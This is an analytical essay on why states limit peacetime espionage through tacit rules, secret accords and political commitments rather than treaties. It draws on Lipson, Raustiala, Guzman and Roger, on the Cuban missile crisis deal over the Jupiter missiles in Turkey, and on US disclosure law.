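# Why States Prefer Informal Understandings to Treaties on Espionage

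## What forms can an understanding about spying take?

Espionage is the secret collection of information that another state wants to protect. Governments condemn it when they are the target but practise it themselves. They have concluded treaties on nuclear testing, prisoners of war and the law of the sea, but none that limits spying between states in peacetime. The limits that do exist come from habits of restraint, private promises and sentences in public declarations.

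A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. It usually takes effect only after ratification, domestic approval that often has to come from the legislature. Any understanding between states short of a ratified treaty is an informal agreement, whether it is an unspoken rule or a long published text. In an influential paper, *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, the political scientist Charles Lipson (1991) called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. He attributed their appeal to speed, flexibility, privacy and the wish to avoid ratification.

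### From silence to ratification

In that article, which Simmons and Steinberg (2007) reprinted in *International Law and International Relations*, Lipson measured informality on two scales, the seniority of the officials making the promise and the way they express it. A president's promise constrains a government more than the same promise from a desk officer. Six forms of expression span most of the second scale. To compare them, suppose two rival states each promise not to recruit agents inside the other's intelligence service.

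In the least formal kind of understanding, nobody says anything. Each service notices that the other has stopped approaching its officers, and holds back in turn. Only the chiefs who give the operational orders approve this tacit rule, and outsiders cannot see it. Because the rule has no agreed wording, a breach looks like any other spy case. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1987) defined tacit bargaining as one state's attempt to influence another's policy choices through its own behaviour, without relying on formal or informal diplomatic exchanges. They counted this as bargaining rather than coercion because the outcome depends on both sides acting voluntarily. One of their examples is a state at war that refrains from using chemical weapons, hoping its opponent will do the same.

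Not all regular behaviour amounts to an agreement. A service might leave its rival's officers alone simply because every past approach has failed. It would then be doing what suits it best whatever the other side does. Game theorists call a stable pattern of such choices a Nash equilibrium, and Lipson refused to count it as cooperation. On his account, tacit cooperation requires each side to take a risk because it expects the other to do the same, so that either could be betrayed and regret its choice. A service that turns away a willing volunteer from the other side, and expects the same in return, meets that test. The two cases are very hard to tell apart from outside, since no one is recruited in either.

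States can still rely heavily on tacit understandings. In its last years the Bretton Woods system, the postwar regime of fixed exchange rates, survived because European central banks tacitly agreed not to convert their main dollar holdings into gold. According to Lipson, the system collapsed when Germany and France gave up that restraint because they believed the United States had abandoned its own tacit commitment to control inflation.

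An understanding is explicit once the parties have stated a limit to each other. It need not be public, written or legally binding. The simplest version is an oral promise, which one service's head might make to the other's at a private meeting. Only those present know the wording, and others may later doubt that the person had the authority to make the promise. A breach therefore tends to lead to an argument about what the two sides meant, or whether they agreed at all. Private parties have a strong reason to put their bargains in writing, because domestic courts refuse to recognise many oral ones. Lipson pointed out that states have no such reason.

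States sometimes put an understanding in writing and keep the document secret. The US Central Intelligence Agency and Israel's Mossad exchange information and also spy on each other without acknowledging it. To clarify the limits, the two countries have signed informal accords, beginning with a secret agreement in 1951. Political leaders or agency heads can approve such an accord, and a handful of officials on each side can read it. If one side breaches it, the other can cite the text, but only in private. The text will also have gaps. Lipson quoted the journalist Wolf Blitzer, who wrote that some spying goes on even among close allies but that planting a "mole" in a friendly country's intelligence community is a very different matter. The parties use complaints and sanctions to work out over time where "normal cheating" ends and a serious violation begins, but they never settle it completely.

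Secret agreements about spying are nearly always informal today, because ratification is public and states register their treaties with the United Nations. In earlier periods neither was true, and states could make secret treaties.

A published political commitment is a public promise that governments do not intend to be legally binding, such as a line in a summit statement. Leaders approve it without a vote in the legislature. If one side then recruits an agent in the other's service, the victim can publicly accuse it of breaking its word but has no legal claim. Governments do make such accusations. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty capping long-range nuclear weapons, but the US Senate never approved it. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviets showed the same restraint. Three years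 later President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet violations of "legal obligations and political commitments", and Lipson read "political commitments" as a reference to SALT II.

An executive agreement is one that the head of government makes on the executive's own authority, usually intending it to be legally binding. Lipson ranked it as the most visible and credible sign of a state's intentions short of a ratified treaty. In the United States, the Case Act of 1972 requires the executive to notify Congress of such agreements. The Senate wanted more, but from the 1950s through the 1980s there was never a majority for requiring the executive to submit them for ratification. If a promise about recruitment took this form, legislators would therefore learn of it but not vote on it, and a breach would violate the head of government's own undertaking, which the legislature knew about.

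A ratified treaty needs the most approval. Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, so the recruitment promise would require a Senate vote on what American intelligence officers may do abroad. The text is public, and the World Court will consider the treaty only if it is registered with the United Nations. A government that breaches a treaty breaks the most solemn promise it can make, in front of every other state. It risks its reputation stake, which is the standing it would lose with other states if they saw it break its word. Lipson argued that states choose the treaty form largely to raise that stake, for themselves as well as the other side, and get something in return.

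The boundaries between these forms are less clear in practice. Downs and Rocke conceded that states rarely negotiate in purely tacit or purely formal ways. A secret accord signed by two presidents may constrain both governments more than a published memorandum between two ministries.

### Bindingness, depth and monitoring

Ranking the six forms from weak to strong would conflate three properties that Raustiala (2005) separated in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*: whether an agreement is legally binding, how much it requires states to change what they do, and whether it provides for anyone to monitor compliance and respond to violations. He called legally binding agreements "contracts", non-binding ones "pledges", and the amount of change required "depth".

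The recruitment promise can combine legal force and depth in almost any way. A ratified treaty forbidding recruitment would be binding but shallow if neither service had ever recruited inside the other. Even an oral promise is deep if one service must drop a prized source to keep it. The same promise may be deep for one party and shallow for the other. Raustiala thought this was common, because powerful states can shape commitments to their liking and leave weaker ones to do more of the adjusting. Governments can also add legal force without adding depth. The White House, for example, presented the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear arms as a legally binding text that codified reductions Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced.

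Monitoring also varies independently of whether an agreement is binding. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, issues non-binding recommendations, yet the political scientist Beth Simmons, whom Raustiala cites, attributed its success to its sustained attention to monitoring and assessment. The legal scholar Dinah Shelton suggested that some non-binding arrangements may have stronger monitoring because states will accept scrutiny in them that they would reject in a binding text. It is hard to see who would monitor a promise about secret agents other than each side's own counterintelligence services.

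Depth matters most in judging whether a promise worked. States can comply perfectly with a shallow agreement without changing their behavior. Raustiala would call such an agreement ineffective, except perhaps if it prevents later backsliding. Compliance with a spying pledge is therefore weak evidence that the pledge worked until someone establishes what the parties would have done without it.

Scholars disagree about whether legal bindingness comes in degrees. In a 2000 article, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues argued that legal obligation varies by degree, as do the precision of rules and the delegation of authority to third parties. For Raustiala, an agreement is either law or not, and only its depth and monitoring vary by degree. His view fits better with how governments handle agreements. Under the American and British rules he described in 2005, non-binding pledges could escape the reporting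 and publication requirements that applied to binding agreements, and states could choose a pledge to avoid registering it with the United Nations. Avoiding these requirements is a considerable attraction for intelligence services making an understanding.

### Whether an informal promise is law

Lipson wrote in 1991 that international lawyers treated virtually all international commitments as binding, whether oral or written and whether made by a head of state or a junior bureaucracy, unless the parties clearly said otherwise. By his account, they considered the State Department's 1981 statement on SALT II a plain legal commitment, even though the Reagan administration debated it for another year. He objected partly because this view lumps together forms that states carefully distinguish, and so cannot explain why states choose one over another.

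Lipson also objected to the word "binding." Domestic contracts bind because courts can enforce them and order compensation. No court has comparable power over states, which must enforce their bargains themselves, so he called "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" in international affairs. Much of the dispute is about what "binding" means, since a lawyer can accept everything he says about enforcement and still maintain that the obligation exists.

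The legal view today leaves more room for non-binding promises than the one Lipson described. The International Law Commission, the United Nations expert body that works on codifying international law, is drafting conclusions on the subject, and the chair of its drafting committee set out the first five in June 2026. According to Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, whether an agreement is legally binding depends on the participants' common intention, which lawyers must assess case by case. Calling a document a memorandum of understanding does not settle the question. A clause stating that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, but other provisions can contradict it. Some members wanted such a clause to create a presumption. Others opposed this and added that the lack of a clause should not be taken to mean that the agreement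 is binding. Where the text does not state whether it is binding, lawyers consider several elements together, including the circumstances of its adoption and what the participants did afterwards.

The draft conclusions cover only written agreements, but they include those made by government agencies, which would seem to include intelligence services. The committee also noted that an unwritten agreement can be legally binding or not. A spoken promise between two spy chiefs could in principle be binding if both governments meant it to be, but that intent would be hard to prove.

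### What a government can deny

Secrecy lets a government deny both that any agreement exists (deniability of the bargain) and that it carried out a particular spying operation (deniability of the act).

The 1962 settlement of the Cuban missile crisis included a deniable bargain. American officials told the Soviets that they "expected" to remove US missiles from Turkey and Italy, but kept this out of the public terms. Some writers have argued that those missiles were never part of a deal, since Washington would soon have withdrawn them anyway. Lipson found the opposite view more convincing, but he still had to argue the point almost thirty years later, which suggests that the arrangement served its purpose well.

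A government's ability to deny an agreement on spying is separate from its ability to deny the spying itself. After a published pledge, neither side can deny the agreement, but a government whose agent goes undetected can still insist that it has kept its word. Under a secret accord, a government may be able to deny the agreement but not the spying. If the police catch its agent and a court tries him in public, the spying is exposed, but the victim cannot complain of a broken promise without revealing that it had made one too.

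### What the spies are after

The promise about recruitment concerns espionage for national security, which governments conduct to learn about threats and to guide their defence and diplomacy. Commercial espionage is a state's theft of business secrets to benefit its own companies. The two differ in purpose, though the target may be the same. A service that copies an aircraft maker's designs so that its air force can defend against the plane is spying for national security. If it gives the same files to a manufacturer at home, it is committing commercial espionage. The victim sees only the intrusion and may not be able to tell which has happened.

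Advanced AI models make military and commercial spying even harder to tell apart, because the same model can be useful to an army and to a company. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities without copying its weights.

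## Why do states often choose informal agreements over treaties?

Lipson's explanation begins with the fact that no court enforces promises between states. Companies, by contrast, bargain knowing that a court could step in, even when they settle a dispute privately. States can agree to arbitration or write a dispute procedure into a treaty, but Lipson noted that these procedures mostly just define and justify limited retaliation, and at most force the violator out of the agreement. He thought states faced much the same obstacles as criminals, whose bargains no judge will enforce and who need their own ways to stop partners from cheating.

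A promise that nobody else will enforce lasts only while each side expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. Reputation affects that calculation because a government that other states have seen cheat will find it harder to obtain useful promises from them. It therefore has reason to keep its word as long as the immediate gain from cheating is smaller than the combined loss of future cooperation and reputation. A breach that no one notices does not harm its reputation, and other states may excuse a breach if the terms were vague or circumstances had changed.

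A treaty makes such excuses harder because its text is public and specific enough for other states to recognise a violation, so a state that breaks a treaty risks more damage to its reputation than one that breaks an informal agreement.

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman found it puzzling that states, which already struggle to make their promises believable, often make them less so by choosing soft law (commitments that are non-binding or loosely worded) or leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement. Lipson argued that the features that make a treaty credible also have drawbacks, which sometimes outweigh the gain. He listed four motives for choosing informal agreements: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to reach agreement quickly, and to keep the ability to revise the terms or walk away. These motives often occur together but work through different mechanisms.

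### Avoiding a visible pledge

Allies, legislators and other rivals outside the agreement draw conclusions from a treaty, sometimes about matters the parties never meant to settle. For example, a formal extradition treaty between two estranged governments would imply that each recognised the other, whereas an informal arrangement to hand over a suspect would not. During the Vietnam War, the United States relied on informal, usually secret agreements with Laos. Lipson explained that a country bordering a guerrilla war may be drawn into the fighting if it helps one side too openly.

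Some bargains are so embarrassing that the parties hide them entirely. One was the understanding about American missiles in Turkey, which helped end the Cuban missile crisis. It is unusually well documented because both sides' records of the key conversations eventually became public.

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and blockaded the island. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy implying that he would withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. A second letter, which reached Washington the next morning, added the condition that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev proposed that both governments declare their pledges at the United Nations and let inspectors verify them on site, with Cuban and Turkish consent. The same day,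 Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot.

Kennedy replied with a formal letter accepting the terms of 26 October and a private assurance about Turkey, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had suggested conveying the assurance orally. The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, would tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be removed once the crisis was over. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later recalled that the nine men in the room agreed to tell no one else. Robert Kennedy was to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet reference to the assurance would void it.

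The two met that evening at the Justice Department. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported that Kennedy did not bring up Turkey until he was asked. Kennedy then said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty but could say nothing about it in public. He explained that NATO's council had formally approved the deployment, and that the president would seriously split the alliance if he announced on his own that the missiles were leaving. He said removing them would take four to five months. Kennedy asked for an answer by the next day and got one. He told Dobrynin on Sunday that it was "a great relief".

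On Monday the Soviets tried to put the understanding in writing. Dobrynin delivered an unsigned letter from Khrushchev to the president that linked the bases in Turkey to the events in Cuba. Robert Kennedy kept it overnight and returned it on 30 October, and his and Dobrynin's accounts of that meeting contradict each other on the essential point. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, Dobrynin (1962) told Moscow that Robert Kennedy had twice confirmed the understanding but would not exchange even the most confidential letters about it. Kennedy said such a letter might surface years later and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. He offered his word instead, named two officials who also knew, and said his brother had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand.

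Kennedy gave his own account in the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962). He reported that he told Dobrynin there could never be "any kind of a deal or arrangement" about the Turkish bases, and that Dobrynin said he understood. But he did mention that Washington expected to work out a satisfactory solution with its NATO allies within four or five months.

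Rusk knew about the assurance, so Kennedy can hardly have written the memorandum to mislead him. He may have wanted a safe version on file. He may also have believed in the distinction, which Bundy and Rusk defended for decades, between making a deal and telling the other side about something the president meant to do anyway. Dobrynin had an interest in reporting a firm commitment to Moscow, but an American witness supports his version. At a 1989 conference in Moscow, President Kennedy's former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted that he had edited *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis. He said Robert Kennedy's diary was "very explicit" that the missiles were part of the deal, and that he had cut this because it was still secret.

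Keeping the deal secret took effort. Bundy wrote that he and his colleagues had "denied in every forum that there was any deal". Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) recounts how two writers close to the president accused Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, of having wanted to trade American bases for Cuban ones. The president had secretly agreed to such a trade, and the story helped conceal it. The National Security Archive (2023) found that when the US Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey in April 1963, its leaders did not know about the agreement behind their orders. However, other documents from the Archive show that Henry Kissinger reported that almost everyone in the Italian leadership believed there was one.

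Lipson wrote about low visibility and hiding agreements. Deniability extends his point, since it lets a government contradict anyone who reveals a hidden agreement. In a volume of his memoirs published in 1974, Khrushchev stated flatly that Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles in exchange. American officials could keep denying this because Robert Kennedy had given the letter back.

Other scholars developed the idea of deniability, mostly by studying covert operations. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argued that rival powers often know about each other's covert interventions and help keep them quiet, because exposure would create pressure to escalate. American officials, for instance, knew that Soviet pilots were flying in the Korean War and did not publicise it. In "Grey Is the New Black" (2018), Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argued that denials are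 often implausible but can still benefit the states that make them. Both works deal mainly with denying covert acts, but the Jupiter story suggests that it is reasonable to extend their arguments to denying agreements. Italian suspicions did not undo the arrangement, and no government had to respond to it officially.

Keeping an agreement secret can also mislead people whose cooperation it depends on. In the early Cold War, West European governments reluctantly agreed to help the United States restrict exports to the Soviet bloc, but insisted on secrecy because the embargo was unpopular at home. The State Department tried to reassure Congress that the allies were helping, but Congress was not convinced, and in 1951 it passed a law to cut off aid to any ally that was not helping.

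### Avoiding ratification

Ratification lets people who did not negotiate an agreement veto it. It also forces the government to defend the agreement in public, where the other side can hear what it tells its domestic critics. Legislators may attach amendments or interpretations, which the foreign partner must then decide whether to accept.

The Panama Canal treaties of 1977 show how difficult it can be to win Senate approval. President Carter's chief of staff had suggested that Carter could choose whether to present them to Congress as a treaty or as an agreement. Lipson thought Carter had no such choice, because the president's authority over foreign affairs was not broad enough to give away the canal and the land around it. Some eighteen heads of state came to the signing, but the key treaty won approval by a single vote, after intense lobbying by the president and significant amendments.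 Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, said, "The Canal has a constituency and the treaty has no constituency." Voters who wanted to keep the canal cared a great deal about it, while everyone else stood to gain only a little from better relations with Latin America.

A treaty awaiting ratification is vulnerable to anything that damages relations in the meantime. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to put off considering SALT II, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons signed that year, and the Senate never returned to it. The invasion had nothing to do with the treaty's missile limits, which survived only because both sides kept observing them informally.

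On less contentious subjects, the drawback of a treaty is mainly the delay and trouble of bringing it into force. The United States and Turkey signed an extradition treaty in June 1979 that did not take effect until January 1981. In 1991 the *Financial Times* reported that American and European officials had dropped the idea of a treaty on competition policy, partly because Congress and every member state of the European Community would have had to approve it. They instead discussed a looser arrangement for sharing information and settling disputes.

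The executive and its agencies gain from skipping ratification. Lipson mentioned foreign intelligence as a field in which agencies can make quiet deals with their foreign counterparts and keep other departments out. The motive to avoid ratification is much weaker for a government with no independent legislature. Hitler and Stalin, for example, divided Eastern Europe in August 1939 through a secret protocol to a formal treaty. They could combine a treaty's formality with secrecy because neither had to show the text to a parliament that might reject it.

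### Reaching agreement quickly

Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* lists in a note how long the major arms treaties took to negotiate, using figures from a 1984 article by Kenneth Adelman, then head of the US arms control agency. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, took more than three years. SALT I, the first agreement limiting long-range missiles, was completed in 1972 after more than two years, and SALT II took seven. The informal settlement of the Cuban missile crisis took about two days from Khrushchev's first letter to his acceptance of Kennedy's terms.

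The contrast exaggerates how much time informality saves. Adelman's figures measure the time the parties spent bargaining, and an informal version of SALT II would still have required them to agree on which weapons counted and how many each side could keep. The bargain over Cuba was also much simpler, and both leaders feared that a war might start if they did not finish that weekend. A fairer measure of the time formality adds is the year and a half between the signing of the Turkish extradition treaty and its entry into force. Even a few weeks' delay would be too long in a crisis, but speed alone seems a weak reason to give up a treaty when nothing is urgent.

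Speed and privacy tend to go together, since a government that needs only a few officials to approve an agreement can act quickly and keep it quiet. But Lipson regarded them as separate reasons and thought either was enough to explain an informal agreement.

### Keeping room to revise or renounce

A treaty fixes terms that suit the parties when they sign it, but those terms may come to favour one party heavily if circumstances change. Suppose two states agree by treaty not to tap each other's undersea cables, and one of them later learns to collect the same messages by satellite. That state no longer needs to tap cables, while the ban still denies its rival the only method it has. The rival can cheat or ask to renegotiate, but the other side has no reason to change the treaty.

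When two states sign an agreement, neither knows which of them will lose by it. Lipson argued that this uncertainty makes governments reluctant to accept long, rigid commitments, even if they intend to keep their word, because they cannot rely on the other state to do the same if it loses by the deal. Fast technical change makes the problem worse because the terms become outdated sooner. An informal agreement is easier to adjust, and abandoning it does less damage to a government's reputation. Negotiators also do not have to foresee every contingency.

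States can also deal with uncertainty within a treaty, by limiting it to a few years or including a clause that lets a party withdraw. The main postwar trade agreement allowed governments to protect an industry temporarily if a surge of imports was damaging it. Informal agreements are most useful when terms need adjusting too often for such provisions to keep up. OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states, sets its production quotas informally, even though they have been central to its members' economies. In a typical communiqué from late 1983, it restated a ceiling of 17.5 million barrels a day and a benchmark price of $29. OPEC's founders had given it an enforcement section, but this had effectively stopped working by 1964.

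Nuclear arms control is the opposite case. Missiles and bombers take years to build, and each side can monitor their deployment by satellite. Each could therefore estimate with some confidence what it would lose under a treaty over the next several years. Lipson expected states to use treaties in such cases and found that they nearly always did, with the observance of SALT II as the only major exception.

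He added that both superpowers had been cautious about treaties on chemical and biological weapons because production was much harder to detect. But two years after his article, governments opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature. It dealt with the detection problem by requiring states to accept inspections. States can thus sometimes make a subject suitable for a treaty by agreeing to more monitoring.

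### Rival explanations

Lipson illustrated the motives he proposed with well-chosen cases but did not test them. Twenty years later Koremenos (2011), a political scientist who studies treaty design, wrote that to her knowledge nobody had systematically tested his insights. Several other accounts explain some of the same facts.

The plainest explanation comes from Anthony Aust, a legal counsellor at the British Foreign Office, whose 1986 article on informal instruments Lipson drew on. Aust counted "the ease with which" officials can amend these instruments among their greatest advantages. If such convenience is the main reason states use them, informal agreements should be about as common in routine administration as in delicate matters. Lipson's point about visible pledges implies that they should be especially common where publicity would hurt someone. Both patterns probably exist, and Lipson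 quoted a judge's remark about a "vast substructure of intergovernmental paper", much of which must be routine. But convenience alone doesn't explain why Robert Kennedy handed back a letter that was already written.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) treats informality as an institutional choice more than as a way around obstacles. It defines hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party has authority to interpret. States can soften any of these features, and the paper argues that they do so when the softer form is the better institutional solution. It gives three reasons for preferring softer forms: they are easier to achieve, help states cope with uncertainty, and intrude less on their sovereignty.

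Abbott and Snidal's account of uncertainty is much the same as Lipson's argument about flexibility. They differ more on how a government will respond to its worries about a treaty. Lipson compared treaties with informal agreements, so he would expect a government that fears the treaty form to drop it. On Abbott and Snidal's account, the government may soften only the feature that worries it. If it worried about foreign judges but not about publicity, it could sign a binding treaty but refuse to let a court interpret it, and would not need a secret oral promise. It could also accept a binding text with vague terms. The American and Soviet arms agreements fit this account fairly well. SALT I was detailed and formal, but the commission it set up to handle disputes could only consult.

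*Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) offers a less flattering explanation, based on domestic politics and power. Roger studied informal organisations that states set up without a treaty and usually without much of a secretariat, such as the G20, the forum of large economies. He counted 31 of them in 1975 and 179 in 2005, when they made up roughly a third of all active intergovernmental organisations.

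Most earlier scholars explained informal bodies by the problems they were meant to solve. On this view, states prefer informality when a matter is urgent or sensitive, or when the future is uncertain. They prefer a formal organisation when members have strong incentives to cheat, because an independent body can report on what each member does and perhaps punish violators. These expectations conflict for spying, which is about as sensitive as any subject states deal with and gives them a very strong incentive to cheat. An explanation based only on the nature of the problem would therefore need a way to decide whether sensitivity or the incentive to cheat matters more.

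Roger looked instead at who makes the choice. Politicians may prefer an informal body because domestic opponents would block a treaty, and independent officials may prefer one because it leaves them freer to run their own affairs abroad. When governments disagree about how formal an arrangement should be, the more powerful ones are likely to get their way. In his statistical analysis of organisations created between 1950 and 2005, the nature of the problem mattered to some extent, but domestic constraints and the independence of officials in powerful states had a strong effect. He also found that regional organisations dealing with the same problem, such as money laundering, differ in how formal they are, which is hard to explain on the older view.

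Lipson had already included ratification and agencies' wish to avoid scrutiny among his reasons, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. But he mostly wrote as if the form of an agreement suited both parties. Roger's account implies that when only one government faces a strong legislature or a hostile electorate, that government should push for informality, while its partner may well want something firmer. This is close to what happened in 1962. Khrushchev first asked for public declarations and inspectors, then for a confidential letter, and finally settled for an oral promise. Robert Kennedy refused the letter, citing his own political future. Lipson attributed the secrecy mainly to American concern about the country's image as a great power, and less to its role in NATO. But Dobrynin's telegram of 30 October fits Roger's account better than the idea that both sides found an oral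 promise the most efficient form.

The legal scholar Jacob Cogan, whom Koremenos cites, argued that states use informal agreements to take account of differences in power and interests that they cannot acknowledge formally. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba publicly, while the United States removed its missiles from Turkey under another pretext. A formal text between equals would have made that difference awkward.

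One case cannot settle the matter, and Roger's statistics cover standing organisations with names and meetings, which are very different from a secret promise about spies. But his account suggests that it is useful to ask whether both governments wanted a limit on espionage to be informal, or whether one of them insisted on informality.

### What American law now requires the executive to disclose

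The ratification and secrecy motives depend on domestic rules, and in the United States those rules have changed since Lipson wrote. Under the original Case Act of 1972, the executive had to send Congress the text of any binding international agreement other than a treaty within sixty days of its taking effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*, if the president thought that publishing an agreement immediately would harm national security, the executive could send it only to the foreign affairs committees of the two chambers, which had to keep it secret. After 1978 the secretary of state decided which arrangements counted as international agreements, and State Department regulations excluded non-binding commitments.

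In late 2022 Congress closed part of this gap. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* called the 1972 law "highly-limited and long-outdated". Since September 2023 the State Department has had to report to Congress every month on both binding agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments", and to explain the legal authority for them. A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if a leading member of a relevant committee asks about it in writing. The law also extends the duty to publish, but Congress still does not vote on these instruments. The committee described the amended law as only a starting point, a basic duty to notify and publish.

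The change has a limited effect on agreements about spying. The statute's definition excludes non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or any part of the intelligence community. A non-binding accord between the CIA and a foreign service therefore remains outside this reporting duty, although the congressional intelligence committees may learn of it under separate oversight laws. A tacit understanding has no text to send, and a political commitment in a summit statement is already public, so reporting it reveals little. The law mainly affects written promises that diplomats negotiate and would rather keep private. If the State Department agreed to a confidential non-binding text on espionage with a rival government today, it would probably have to show it to Congress.

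## How much commitment do states give up by staying informal?

A government that avoids a treaty for any of Lipson's four motives stakes less of its reputation and leaves more room to argue about what counts as a breach. Its promise is also often tied to the leader who made it, so the next government may feel free to drop it.

Treaties and informal agreements differ only in how much they commit a state, and a government can lose standing over a promise that was never part of a treaty. In the late 1970s the Carter administration first supported and then opposed the deployment of neutron bombs, a new kind of nuclear weapon, by NATO forces. European leaders had already backed the plan in public, which did them considerable political harm. Lipson recounts in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that the United States tried to repair the damage by proposing to put new Pershing II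 missiles in Europe, and then stood by that plan despite growing public protest.

Signing a treaty adds little to the word of a government that nobody trusts. Lipson's example is the pact between Hitler and Stalin, which was useful to them because each gained territory at once and did not have to rely on the other's promises.

### When is a promise worth keeping?

Lipson did not express his argument as a formula, but a one-line condition can illustrate it. A government keeps its promise when

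G ≤ p(L + R)

G is what a state would gain by cheating, and p is the chance that others detect the cheating and recognise it as a breach. L is the future cooperation the state would then lose, and R is the reputation it has at stake.

Suppose G is 10, L is 12, and R is 8 for a treaty but only 2 for a tacit rule. A state that is caught then loses 20 under the treaty and 14 under the tacit rule. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

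| Chance of detection and recognition (p) | Expected cost of cheating on a treaty | Expected cost of cheating on a tacit rule | Which promise holds if G = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 4.2 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 12 | 8.4 | Only the treaty |
| 0.8 | 16 | 11.2 | Both |

The government keeps the treaty once p reaches 0.5 and the tacit rule once p reaches about 0.71. The form of the promise matters only between those two values, because the government would break either promise below 0.5 and keep either above 0.71. A public pledge, such as the one the United States and China made in 2015 on commercial cyber theft, would presumably have a reputation stake between 2 and 8.

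The band shifts as the temptation grows. If cheating is worth 16, the treaty holds only if p is at least 0.8, and the tacit rule fails even if every breach is detected. If cheating is worth more than 20, neither promise holds. As Lipson pointed out, a promise can also survive with no reputation at stake if the cooperation it protects is valuable enough. With R at zero and G at 10, p must be at least about 0.83.

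So far p has been the same for both forms, which favors the tacit rule. Suppose the victim discovers three-quarters of breaches under either form. Under a treaty, other states might accept four out of five of these as breaches, so p is 0.6. Under an unwritten rule they might accept only two out of five, so p is 0.3. The expected loss from cheating is then 12 under the treaty and 4.2 under the tacit rule. More than half of that gap comes from the rule's vagueness and the rest from the smaller reputation stake. States could therefore recover much of the lost commitment by writing clear terms, even in a text with no legal force.

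L and R also lie in the future, and leaders differ in how much they care about the future. Lipson noted that a government that heavily discounts future rewards does best to sacrifice its reputation for an immediate gain. This is one reason a change of government endangers an informal promise. The new leaders may value the cooperation less, and they can blame the promise on their predecessors.

### Why would states choose a promise that is easier to break?

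In *The Design of International Agreements*, Guzman (2003) explained states' choice of weak promises by looking at who gains when someone breaks one. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other company, so the penalty does not make the contract less valuable to the two of them together. States almost never pay each other damages. If Russia violated an arms agreement with the United States, Guzman wrote, it would lose reputation around the world, but the United States would not gain what Russia lost.

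When one state cheats, the reputation it loses is therefore a pure loss for the two states together. Guzman divided the possible circumstances into three groups, shown as the rows of the table. In the first, both states would comply under any form of agreement, so a stronger form makes no difference. In the second, they would comply only under the stronger form, which benefits both. In the third, they would cheat anyway, and the stronger form only increases the loss of reputation. States should choose the stronger form if they expect the benefit in the second group to exceed the loss in the third.

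He illustrated this with two countries deciding whether to let a tribunal hear disputes about their agreement. Each receives 5 if both comply. Without a tribunal they comply half the time and otherwise receive nothing, so each expects 2.5. With a tribunal, each also loses 2 through damage to its reputation when there is a violation. If the tribunal raises the chance of compliance to 60 per cent, each expects 3 minus 0.8, or 2.2, so they are better off without it. At 70 per cent each expects 2.9, so they should include it. The tribunal is worth having only if it raises compliance above about 64 per cent.

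The same reasoning can lead states to ask less of each other. In another of Guzman's examples, an ambitious agreement is worth 100 to the two sides together, but a 50 per cent chance of a violation that would reduce this by 30 brings its expected value down to 85. A weaker version is worth 95 and carries a 10 per cent chance of the same loss, so its expected value is 92. The states would choose the weaker terms even though the ambitious ones would be worth more if both sides kept them.

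Intelligence services have good reason to expect violations of any limit on spying and to doubt that they would detect most of those violations. On Guzman's account, a treaty would then mainly increase the losses from violations it failed to prevent. Both his account and Lipson's explanation fit the absence of treaties on espionage.

The two accounts conflict over flexibility. Guzman accepted that domestic politics helps to explain informal agreements, but found the flexibility argument largely unconvincing. A state wants freedom for itself but wants its partner held to the bargain, so loosening the promise for both makes it less valuable to both. Looser promises would help them only if the penalties for breaking a treaty were so severe that states kept promises they would jointly be better off abandoning, and Guzman thought international penalties were far too weak for that.

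The point about weak penalties partly undermines his theory. If a state loses little by breaking a treaty, fear of that loss gives states little reason to avoid treaties. His explanation still works if treaties also improve compliance very little, but he gave no measurements of either effect.

Another difficulty is that Guzman's theory probably explains agreements between friendly states better than agreements between rivals. Guzman assumed that the victim of a violation gains little from the offender's disgrace beyond a better idea of how far to trust it. He allowed that political leaders might benefit at home from imposing sanctions, which would reduce what states stand to lose by signing treaties. Rivals may gain a good deal more than that. In the 1980s the Reagan administration cited Soviet violations of arms agreements as a reason to continue its own cruise missile programme. If each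 side can benefit from exposing the other, those benefits offset at least part of the loss that a violation causes the pair.

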